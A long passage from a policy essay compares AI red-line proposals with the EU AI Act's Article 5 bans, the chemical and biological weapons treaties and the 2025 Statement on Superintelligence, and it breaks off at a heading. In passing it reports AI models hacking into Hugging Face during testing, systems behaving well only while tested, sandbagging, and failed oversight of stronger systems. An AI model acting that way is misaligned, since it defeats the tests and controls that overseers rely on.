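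The organisers' main reply to sceptics is that states have agreed on red lines before, but the precedents they cite are uneven. The Biological Weapons Convention, which they cite as proof that rivals can cooperate, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The UN Declaration on Human Cloning, another of their examples, isn't binding.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is a better precedent for the Call's deadline. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to negotiate the treaty, and they signed it 14 months later without the United States, Russia or China. The Call allowed slightly more time than that, so its deadline was not unreasonable in itself. But the negotiators in 1996 already knew which object they wanted to ban, and a country could keep its own soil free of mines whatever the great powers did. A coalition that banned self-replicating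 AI without the United States and China would leave out the countries where most of the leading developers work.

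## Bans already in law: the EU AI Act and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Mine Ban Treaty and the proposed nuclear freeze named objects that an inspector could count. Most AI red lines don't, but neither do two bans already in law. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act forbids certain practices, such as manipulating people into harming themselves, however capable the software is. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids any toxic chemical intended for a weapon, including chemicals not yet invented.

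Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 and began with eight bans. They cover harmful manipulation, social scoring, predicting crimes from a personality profile alone, and exploiting people's age, disability or poverty. They also cover scraping photographs in bulk for facial recognition, reading emotions at work or school, inferring traits such as race or religion from people's bodies, and live facial recognition by police in public places. A company can break most of them by selling a system in the EU, putting it into service or using it.

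### Harmful manipulation

To enforce the ban on manipulation, a regulator has to prove four things. First, a company sold, supplied or used an AI system. Second, the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Third, those techniques aimed to materially distort people's behaviour, or had that effect, by making people much less able to make an informed decision. Fourth, the resulting behaviour caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

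"Significant" and "materially" raise the same difficulty as "unduly" and "substantially" in the IDAIS red lines. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) devote about 14 pages to this sentence. To decide whether harm is significant, regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A bruise is normally too minor to count, but a serious effect on somebody's health is enough. To judge distortion, the Commission borrows a consumer-law test based on how an average person in the targeted group would react.

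Under the guidelines, a company can also break the ban without intending to manipulate anybody. One example is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. If some users could foreseeably follow the advice and have a heart attack, and the provider took no proper precautions, the ban applies even though the company meant to improve their health. The ban also covers systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data. This is sensible, because developers often don't know what a model has learned.

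A harder case would be a companion app whose chatbot tells users that it will be lonely if they cancel. Suppose the company runs an experiment in which 40 of every 100 users who try to cancel stay when the chatbot says this, compared with 25 when it doesn't. The chat logs prove that the company used the technique, and the experiment is good evidence that it changed about 15 decisions in 100. But a discount would change decisions too, and the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. The regulator would have to argue that a false claim of loneliness impairs people's judgement in a way that a discount does not.

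Significant harm would be even harder to prove. An unwanted subscription of €10 a month is a nuisance, but a teenager withdrawing from friends is more serious. The experts who met in London in December 2025 could not agree on how to prove this kind of psychological harm, and Article 5 leaves regulators and courts to decide case by case. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission recommends reading the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

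One of the Commission's examples resembles the IDAIS red line on deception. A system that recognises a test, behaves well until the test ends and then resumes its bad behaviour may break the ban if significant harm is reasonably likely. But the Act exempts most research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, so Article 5 would probably not have applied to them even if it had banned hacking.

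### Social scoring

The ban on social scoring applies to systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must also lead, or be capable of leading, to worse treatment. That treatment must occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

Two insurance examples in the European Commission's guidelines show the difference. A life insurer breaks the ban if it obtains unrelated spending data from a bank and its AI system uses the data to recommend higher premiums for some customers. A car insurer may raise a driver's premium because a device in the car shows that he speeds, as long as the increase is proportionate to the risk. Both companies could use the same model, but an inspector can tell the cases apart by finding out where the data came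 from and what each company did with the score.

The guidelines clarify some of the ban's wording. A score may be a number, a ranking or a label, and the ban covers private companies as well as governments. Having an official make the final decision doesn't avoid the ban if the score still plays "a sufficiently important role" in it. This would be easy to show for an official who follows the score in 98 of 100 cases, but it is less clear for one who follows it in 60, since she might have reached many of the same decisions without it.

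When a regulator checks a scoring system, its provider and its user must each show that their part in the practice is legitimate. The Venice signatories wanted to place a similar burden of proof on AI developers. The burden is easier to meet for scoring systems, because a company can show which data it used and how it treated people, whereas nobody knows how to show that an advanced model will never copy itself.

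The exceptions are large. Employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in specified serious crimes. They normally need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority first. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the EU could not add a red line on autonomous weapons or nuclear command to Article 5 without changing the scope of the whole law.

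### Why conduct is usually enough

A regulator doesn't need to know the full extent of a model's capabilities to enforce most of these bans. A tax office could break the ban on social scoring with a small statistical model. If its records show that it cut off 2,000 families' benefits because of irrelevant data, the case doesn't depend on elicitation. Sandbagging doesn't matter either, because good behaviour in a test doesn't excuse what the office did.

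The ban on manipulation is a partial exception, because a regulator may act before a product has harmed anyone if the product is capable of distorting people's behaviour. But the regulator only has to assess how a product on sale is likely to affect its users, not what an expert could make the underlying model do with months of extra training.

When a ban targets conduct, evidence of a violation often arrives after people have suffered. In one of the Commission's examples, which it compares to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a tax authority profiles families for suspected fraud, using criteria such as low income and dual nationality, and orders many of them to repay benefits. Article 5 would allow a regulator to stop such a system earlier, but only if somebody noticed it. Bans on conduct therefore work best against harms that build up one person at a time and that a court can partly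 remedy.

### The bans added in December 2026

Two more bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) forbids AI systems that generate realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include these bans. The Council, where national governments meet, and the Parliament each introduced a version in 2026. The immediate cause was an outcry after Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, produced sexualised images of real people.

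The new bans come closer than the original eight to restricting a capability. A provider breaks them by selling a system intended to produce the forbidden material. A provider also breaks them if the system's design, training or "capabilities" make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. A user breaks them only by deliberately trying to produce the material.

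Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped draft the ban, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it". The final text is milder. Its preamble lets companies develop the technical ability to generate images, and the ban applies when they sell a system without adequate safeguards. This is closer to OpenAI's policy for Astra than to the IDAIS red lines.

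A law that refers to what a system can produce raises the problems of measurement again. Suppose a company's filter blocks all but 1 in 10,000 abusive requests, and people make 100,000 a day. The system would still produce about ten illegal images daily, although hardly any individual user could get one on purpose. The European Union set no acceptable failure rate. The preamble's test is whether the safeguards match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material.

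The ban on selling systems not intended for this purpose also excludes results that require "significant technical modification". This limits how much effort a tester may put into trying to produce the material, but regulators will have to decide whether an afternoon of extra training by a hobbyist is significant. Even so, the tests should be easier than tests of weapons assistance, because an inspector can see what an image shows within seconds, without an eight-week laboratory trial.

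### Enforcement so far

A company that breaks Article 5 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the larger figure once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €3.5 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a website operator with €1 million in turnover could be fined at most €70,000.

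The EU has been slow to put the bans into practice. The Commission's first guidelines are dated two days after the original bans took effect, and governments had another six months to name the authorities that would enforce the bans. In December 2026, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not done so, and appointments in 11 other countries were temporary, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The Commission was also late with guidelines on the new bans, publishing a draft on the day those bans took effect and inviting comments until 8 January 2027.

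On that day, nine of the ten most popular websites in the EU for digitally undressing people were still accessible, according to a count by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reported by UA.News. One day is too soon to call the ban a failure. The harder problem is finding the operator, who may be outside the EU and have no assets there to seize. The ban's wording is hardly an obstacle, because a site that advertises this service has an obvious purpose.

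The Commission therefore started with companies it could reach. It sent requests for information to Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta about how they stop nudification apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. People can also complain to regulators or go to court. No authority seems to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December 2026, so its deterrent effect is still mostly a guess. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the new ban at least to make large companies think harder about safeguards. That seems plausible, because they have the most turnover to lose.

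### A ban on purposes, with a list attached

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. It treats every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion.

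The criterion keeps the ban from going out of date. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The treaty's lists did not include it, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. Member states added Novichoks the following year, the first time they had changed the lists.

But an inspector can't measure intention, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what governments must declare and where inspectors look.

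| Schedule | What it lists | Example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals with few or no peaceful uses | Sarin, a nerve agent | One tonne per country in total, for research, medical or protective purposes |
| 2 | Chemicals with some commercial use that pose a significant risk | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | Declarations and inspections, usually starting at 1 and 10 tonnes a year |
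| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Phosgene, used in plastics | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year, possible inspections above 200 |

Phosgene shows how the ban and the lists work together. It probably killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, and today factories use several million tonnes of it a year to make foam and plastics. A plant that makes 45,000 tonnes a year and turns all of it into an ingredient for foam has a lawful purpose, but its government still has to declare the plant to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW can then send inspectors at five days' notice to check that the plant matches the declaration and isn't making any Schedule 1 chemicals.

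If the owner puts 5 tonnes of phosgene into artillery shells, he breaks the treaty, even though 5 tonnes is far below the threshold for a declaration. The thresholds only determine who has to report and accept inspections. A state can't escape the ban on weapons by making 29 tonnes, just under the threshold, or by choosing a poison that isn't on the list.

The reference to "types and quantities" also lets inspectors partly judge intention from what they can observe. A foam factory has an obvious reason to hold 50 tonnes of phosgene, while an army depot does not. But quantities can't settle every case. A 1% error in measuring the plant's annual output would be 450 tonnes, about three times the weight of chlorine Germany released in its first large gas attack, at Ypres in 1915. Inspectors must therefore also look for equipment that a foam factory wouldn't need.

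### How Syria evaded the system

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack had killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversaw the destruction of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material that Syria declared. But investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations later concluded that Syrian helicopters had dropped chlorine on towns in 2014 and 2015. The OPCW also found that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

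Chlorine is not on any schedule, because cities need it to treat their water and industry uses enormous amounts. The general-purpose criterion clearly prohibited Syria's chlorine attacks, but routine declarations and inspections didn't cover the chemical. Adding chlorine to the schedules would have helped very little, because Syria had ordinary reasons to own it, and even with a perfect count of the cylinders, inspectors could not have known which ones the air force planned to drop.

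Syria also evaded the controls on listed chemicals. Investigators blamed the government for a sarin attack in 2017, more than three years after it promised to give up all its chemical weapons. Routine inspections mostly cover what governments declare, so they are weak at finding hidden stockpiles. The treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state at short notice. No government asked for one in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

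The investigators reached their first findings against Syria in August 2016, a little over two years after the earliest of those attacks. Punishment took longer and was weak. Russia vetoed an extension of the joint investigation in 2017, and the treaty's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. Syria's violations don't make the treaty a failure, because by 2023 its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared.

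### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar criterion. It forbids germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. But it has no schedules or inspectors, and the treaty itself does not require the reports that members submit about their laboratories.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons programme but had no right under the Biological Weapons Convention to visit the facility. A state could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. In Syria, by contrast, investigators established the main facts in about two years, despite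 a civil war and the government's denials.

Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of biotechnology companies and of its own defensive research. The first objection has some force, because inspectors can learn less from the quantity of a biological agent than from the quantity of a chemical one. A laboratory can grow a large amount of bacteria from one small vial, so destroying a stockpile achieves little if somebody keeps a sample. But even imperfect inspections would have been better than none, since the Soviet Union had already run a secret weapons programme without them, and anthrax leaked from one of its plants at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people.

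### What an AI list would contain

An AI treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would start with an open-ended ban on building or using AI for certain purposes, such as mass-casualty weapons. Three lists would then determine what developers must report. The strictest might cover software with almost no peaceful use, such as agents built to spread through other people's computers, and allow a few licensed laboratories to keep samples for defensive research. A middle list could cover specialised models and datasets, such as those that help to design viruses. The last would cover items with many ordinary uses, such as large data centres, general-purpose models and training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

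As with phosgene, a system on this last list wouldn't be illegal, but its developer would have to declare it and accept visits from inspectors, who could begin with AI chips, as a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes. A British bill to ban superintelligence also borrows the idea of precursors. Such a list could expose a secret training run, much as the chemical schedules can expose an undeclared plant. But it would share the weakness of the controls on chlorine, because a developer can use a lawful model for an unlawful purpose without changing anything an inspector would count.

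The analogy is weaker for loss of control, because the general-purpose criterion depends on what people intend. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face, and the tests that led to it had a lawful purpose, so a criterion based only on purpose would have permitted them. To prevent such accidents, a treaty would also need rules about AI systems' abilities or the conditions in which companies test them.

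A more basic difference is that a chemical's properties are fixed. Phosgene is equally poisonous in every country and every year, so two laboratories can analyse a sample and agree on what it is. A model's abilities can grow when somebody trains it further, connects it to new tools or builds a better scaffold around it, so a certificate issued for it might be wrong a few months later.

Listing models by name wouldn't solve this, because a developer could train a listed model for one more day and rename it. The chemical schedules deal with a similar trick by listing whole families of related molecules, including some that nobody has made. An AI list could likewise cover every model derived from a listed one. But a company can also train a new model on an old one's answers, which passes on abilities without copying any of the old model's internal numbers. Chemists can tell from a molecule's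 structure whether it belongs to a family, but there is no comparable test for a model.

Listing the compute used for training would be more stable, since later changes to a model can't reduce that figure. But it wouldn't show what the model can do now. A workable list would therefore have to attach duties to the company and its data centres as well as the model, and require new tests after significant changes. If anyone can download the model, though, the developer and the inspector may be unable to identify who is making those changes.

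## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, a month after the launch of the Global Call. In one sentence, its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", lasting at least until scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in". A short preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban is open-ended, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the statement has no equivalent of the convention's lists that inspectors use to decide where to look.

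Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Yao, who had signed the Global Call, also signed this statement. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), a republication of the launch announcement, also lists people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, once President Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The institute later counted 134,015 signatures. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu signed, but none of the heads of the leading American AI companies did. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that he invited all of them.

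The institute's open letter of March 2023 was much more specific. It called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

### What counts as superintelligence

The best-known definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). Researchers at Google DeepMind later proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI", which rates a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it covers (reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, 2024). A system reaches the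 top level if it "outperforms 100% of humans", but it is a superintelligence only if it is also general. The chess program Stockfish is at the top level but is not a superintelligence, because it is narrow.

The table applies these two definitions and the Statement's preamble to three imaginary systems.

| System | Bostrom | Levels of AGI | Statement's preamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman at mathematics and coding, poor at everything else | No | No, "superhuman narrow AI" | No |
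| 10,000 agents, each as good as a competent professional | Possibly, as a group | Unclear whether the group is one system | Unclear whether "all humans" means each person or everybody together |
| Superhuman at AI research only | No | No, "superhuman narrow AI" | No |

The mathematician looks like an easy case, since every definition excludes it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan, describes a harder one in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate recorded after the launch. He imagines a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, advanced many sciences and begun to speed up AI research. It also codes and reasons about law better than anyone. Ball expects such a system by about 2030 and doesn't think it would be inherently dangerous. Parts of it already exist. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues,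 2026) mentions an AI system that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch.

Whether Ball's system would be illegal depends on small differences in wording. If it were still bad at managing people, for example, it would probably not meet the preamble's standard of "essentially all cognitive tasks". But the launch announcement defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, so the result would depend on which tasks were counted. The system would qualify if 60 out of 100 tasks came from mathematics, science, law and programming, but could fall well short if only 30 did.

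The 10,000 agents are a harder case. Working around the clock, they put in as many hours as 42,000 people on a 40-hour week. Bostrom allows for this kind of superintelligence. According to *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), he describes a collective form as well as systems that think faster or better than people. But while no single person could match these agents at running an airline, the same is true of an ordinary airline company. If "all humans" means each human separately, the definition comes close to covering a large company. If it means humanity as a whole, 10,000 ordinary agents fall far short of it.

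Genewein and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, avoid this ambiguity by defining superintelligence as a system more capable than large human organisations. This definition is probably closer to what the signatories fear, but it would be awkward to test because an inspector can't easily get an organisation of, say, 10,000 people to do the same tasks for comparison.

A group of agents could also cross the threshold for superintelligence without anyone developing a new model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends continue. At that rate, the budget that now runs 10,000 agents would run 640,000 copies of the same model after three years. A ban on "development" might not cover running them.

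None of the definitions covers a system that excels only at AI research, even though its owner could use it to build a system that meets all of them. Genewein and colleagues list this kind of recursive improvement as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. The preamble would therefore allow a system that might be the last step before superintelligence.

Even with a settled definition, somebody would have to measure the gap between the AI and people. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to do this by sorting tasks into families and comparing the AI with teams of human experts in each. The AI has to win by a statistically significant margin in every family, among other requirements. For each family, the margin is

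m = (AI's average score − experts' average score) ÷ (s ÷ √n),

where n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the AI's lead from one task to the next. The AI wins the family if m is at least 2, for example.

This is precise, but it measures confidence that there is a lead and reveals little about the size of that lead. Suppose the AI leads by 1 point out of 100 and s is 10. With 100 tasks, m is 1 and the AI fails. With 400 tasks, m is 2 and it passes, although its lead is still 1 point. A developer could therefore try to stay below the line by asking for a test with fewer tasks. Bostrom's "greatly" and the preamble's "significantly" presumably mean a large lead, but neither Bostrom nor the preamble gives a number.

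### The timing problem

A ban on developing superintelligence also has to work before there is any superintelligence to test. The difficulty follows from three premises.

1. Whether a system is superintelligent depends on what the finished system can do.
2. Nobody can measure what it can do before it exists.
3. A ban on development has to stop the developer before it exists.

If all three are true, whoever enforces the ban has to act on an earlier sign, such as the size of a training run or the results of weaker models, and that sign will sometimes be wrong.

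Developers can estimate some of a system's abilities in advance, so the claim that nobody can measure them is a little too strong. Training a large model takes months, and developers test partly trained versions along the way. They also use scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from training compute. Genewein and colleagues consider these highly predictive over a limited range but note that simple ones sometimes fail. A regulator might therefore predict a small advance fairly well but misjudge a large one. The forecast would also leave out any tools people later gave the model and the number of copies they ran.

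Ball would disagree that the law has to act so early. He prefers to let companies release new technology, let courts deal with the harm it does, and base standards on that experience. He concedes that lawsuits are a poor remedy for a disaster whose cost exceeds everything the company owns. Tegmark replies that this approach worked for cars, where people could learn from accidents, but that nobody could regulate a superintelligence after it took over the world. If he is right about the danger, it seems hard to justify waiting for accidents, and even waiting until release may be too late. OpenAI, for example, never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

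The effect of an unreliable sign depends on how rare dangerous projects are. Suppose developers plan 1,000 large training runs, of which 10 would lead to superintelligence, and a regulator using the sign correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous runs and 90% of the harmless ones. The regulator would stop 9 dangerous runs and 99 harmless ones, and would let one dangerous run go ahead.

Tegmark puts the chance of losing control above 90% if governments regulate nothing, so he would readily accept 11 lost projects for each dangerous one. The run that got through would worry him much more. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, and at that level of risk the regulator has cancelled 108 useful projects for almost no benefit. Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* reports that Ball later said he had made this number up on the spot, but he clearly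 thinks the risk is small. He and Tegmark disagree about how strict a ban should be largely because they disagree about that risk.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz signed the Statement, and in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* he reads it as forbidding any action with a "substantial chance" of directly creating superintelligence. This addresses the timing problem by banning a risk instead of a result, but someone must then estimate each project's risk and decide whether, say, 2% is substantial. Mowshowitz adds that many critics think superintelligence is a long way off, so by their own account a reasonable ban would hardly affect AI development for years. That follows only if the early sign used to trigger the ban is accurate. Ball predicts that in practice a government would allow GPT-6 and ban GPT-7 because it sounded too frightening.

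### Who would lift the ban?

The signatories name two conditions for ending the prohibition and nobody to decide when the world has met them.

To judge whether there was a scientific consensus, somebody would have to choose which scientists to count and how large a majority to require. Suppose 80% of 2,000 AI researchers thought a plan was safe. Many of them might work for companies that wanted to go ahead, and the other 20% might include most of the specialists in controlling AI. In the debate, Tegmark says he wants independent experts with no money at stake to assess companies' evidence. This would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also exclude many of the people who know the most advanced systems best.

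The signatories also seem to mean different things by "safely". Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and would accept a sufficiently low risk. Tegmark cites the nuclear industry, where he says a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. A project with a risk just below that level would meet that standard but not Bengio's. The actor Stephen Fry says superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control, in which case no evidence could satisfy him.

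Another difficulty is that whether "it will be done safely" depends on who does it. Scientists might agree that one company had a safe method and its rival did not, but lifting a general ban would let both proceed. Licences for individual projects would solve this. Tegmark's proposals for the law include something like them, but the Statement does not.

Public buy-in is even harder to define or measure. The institute's own poll covered only the United States, while the danger, if it is real, extends to everybody. A signatory argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that the benefits, however, would be concentrated. These are good reasons to ask the whole world, but then somebody has to decide whether support in one country can outweigh opposition in another, and how to ask people whose governments don't hold free elections.

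A commenter on Tegmark's LessWrong post likes the condition of scientific consensus but not the condition of public support, and lists the smallpox vaccine, seatbelts and unleaded petrol as good things that many people opposed. Another replies that the Statement doesn't require a referendum, only some way for humanity to have a say. Companies could try to manufacture public support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, remembers hearing at OpenAI that "we need to sell the public on AGI". A company with a large advertising budget might find it easier to win over the public than to solve the scientific problem.

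The ban could easily be permanent. The wording "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary for lifting it but not sufficient, and there is no date for a review. Tegmark reports that a leading proposal for controlling superintelligence, in which weaker systems help people oversee stronger ones, failed 92% of the time in his research group's most optimistic scenario. Some signatories would object even to a safe superintelligence. According to Tegmark, faith leaders saw a threat to human dignity, while politicians from Bannon to Bernie Sanders feared that workers would end up living on handouts.

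Ball wrote that the condition about safety concerned him, and that he would have kept quiet if the Statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the condition was added to win over people like Ball. Ball argues that researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. A ban that ends when this research succeeds therefore has to let somebody do it, whereas a permanent ban can forbid it.

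### The gene-editing precedent

Biologists had already tried a prohibition with similar conditions. In December 2015, the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. The difficult issue was germline editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that children inherit the change.

The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) gives the summit organisers' conclusion that it would be irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". These two conditions are very close to the Statement's. The organisers also wanted regulatory oversight of any clinical use and regular reviews of the question as science and opinion changed. They created no body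 to enforce any of this, though many countries already had laws against germline editing. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* called the conclusion "inconclusive".

The embryo-editing case may be inconclusive, but its limit was much clearer than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence. Scientists could edit embryos in the laboratory as long as they did not use them to start a pregnancy, and two inspectors would agree on whether a pregnancy had begun. The limit also left room for the safety research that had to come first, which Ball thinks a superintelligence ban cannot do.

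Three years later, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui crossed it. In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, news broke that he had edited embryos to make them resistant to HIV and that twin girls had been born. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers called the claim "deeply disturbing" and criticised the experiment's weak medical reason, poor design, ethical failures and secrecy. They could only recommend an independent investigation. The punishment came from a Chinese court, which sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, after the twins had been born.

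The organisers still considered clinical use irresponsible, but they now wrote that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards trials. Their new criteria included strict oversight, a compelling medical need and a lack of reasonable alternatives. They replaced the condition of broad societal consensus with "attention to societal effects", and expected public acceptance to vary between jurisdictions. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, chaired both committees, and four other members served on both.

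The revision was arguably sensible, since nobody could say what a global consensus would look like. But it shows how easily a small committee can soften a condition about public opinion when nobody else has the authority to interpret it. If the institute or a group of eminent scientists had the same authority over a superintelligence ban, its condition about public opinion might not last long either.

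A third summit, in London in 2023, concluded that heritable editing was still unacceptable, and He's experiment did not start a rush of imitators. Scientific disapproval and national law seem to have worked reasonably well together, so supporters of the Statement can take some comfort. But germline editing had a small market and many opponents within the profession, while AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. The possible harm from a single violation is also very different. He's experiment put a few children at risk, whereas the signatories fear that one superintelligence could end human control of the world.

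### Enforcement and concentrated power

Ball's most important objection is about who would hold power under a ban. If safety research requires building parts of a superintelligence, governments would presumably authorise a group to do it. That group would have a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology, perhaps as part of a "global governmental cartel". Ball's nightmare is a state in which a few people control this technology, a protected middle class lives off legal privileges, and everybody else has little say. He thinks licensing could make this substantially more likely.

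Mowshowitz accuses Ball of offering only two options, a race to build superintelligence and a world body with unchecked power. Simeon, another supporter, points out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power to that extent. Tegmark thinks the race itself would concentrate power in the hands of a few people in San Francisco. Both dangers seem real. But a ban that mainly required inspectors to look for unauthorised projects would not create a monopoly on superintelligence, because nobody would be building it. The risk Ball describes comes from the research exemption, so it depends on how many groups receive it and who supervises them.

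Ball also worries about who would sit on the regulator. He says he wouldn't be concerned if the nine Supreme Court justices voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expects they would say no every time, but a panel with union representatives might block the same model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark agrees that people signed the statement for many different reasons, and says he would be very happy to start with one light requirement. Before launching a model, a company would have to make a good quantitative case that the model will not overthrow the US government.

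That is a much smaller demand than the Statement's, and it reflects a change in Tegmark's approach during the debate. He argues that a law doesn't need to define superintelligence. He wants governments to specify the harms they won't accept and make companies prove that their systems won't cause them, as drug companies do for their drugs. This avoids the problem of defining superintelligence, but like the Venice signatories' proposal, it puts the burden of proof on developers and faces the same shortage of convincing proofs. A rule about launching a model also wouldn't ban companies from developing one. Ball correctly remarks at the end that Tegmark spent little time defending the actual Statement.

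Tegmark's main example is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that he says caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The real number was probably somewhat over 10,000 worldwide, and very few were American, because an official at the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the drug without better evidence. The true history supports his argument better than his version does, but it still concerns the sale of a drug that the company had already developed.

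Ball replies that regulators rarely ask anybody to prove a negative. Aviation authorities check that a plane's turbine blades meet a particular chemical standard, and that thousands of other components meet theirs, rather than making the manufacturer prove that the plane will never crash. Engineers can write such standards because they know how planes fail. They mostly don't know how general-purpose AI fails, which is an argument against expecting useful standards soon, but could equally be an argument for waiting before building superintelligence.

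Other critics doubt that anyone would obey a ban. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* compares it to asking oil companies to stop drilling in an energy crisis, because investors want returns and armies want an advantage. Tegmark answers that no government would gain from a machine it could not control, least of all the Chinese Communist Party. He says that Elon Musk told Chinese officials in spring 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running their country, and that China issued its first AI regulations within a month. His account is second-hand, and China had already published draft rules for generative AI that April, before Musk visited Beijing. Tegmark's general argument is more convincing, but a government that fears losing control may still build the machine if it expects a rival to do so first.

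A commenter on Tegmark's post who appears to work at OpenAI raises a different problem, that a prohibition would push companies or countries to develop AI in secret. Secret projects would be worse for safety than open ones, since nobody outside could check them. This is a strong objection to a ban without inspections. If the ban includes inspections, the strength of the objection depends on how well inspectors can find hidden projects, which in turn depends on what they are looking for.

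### Is a vague demand useful?

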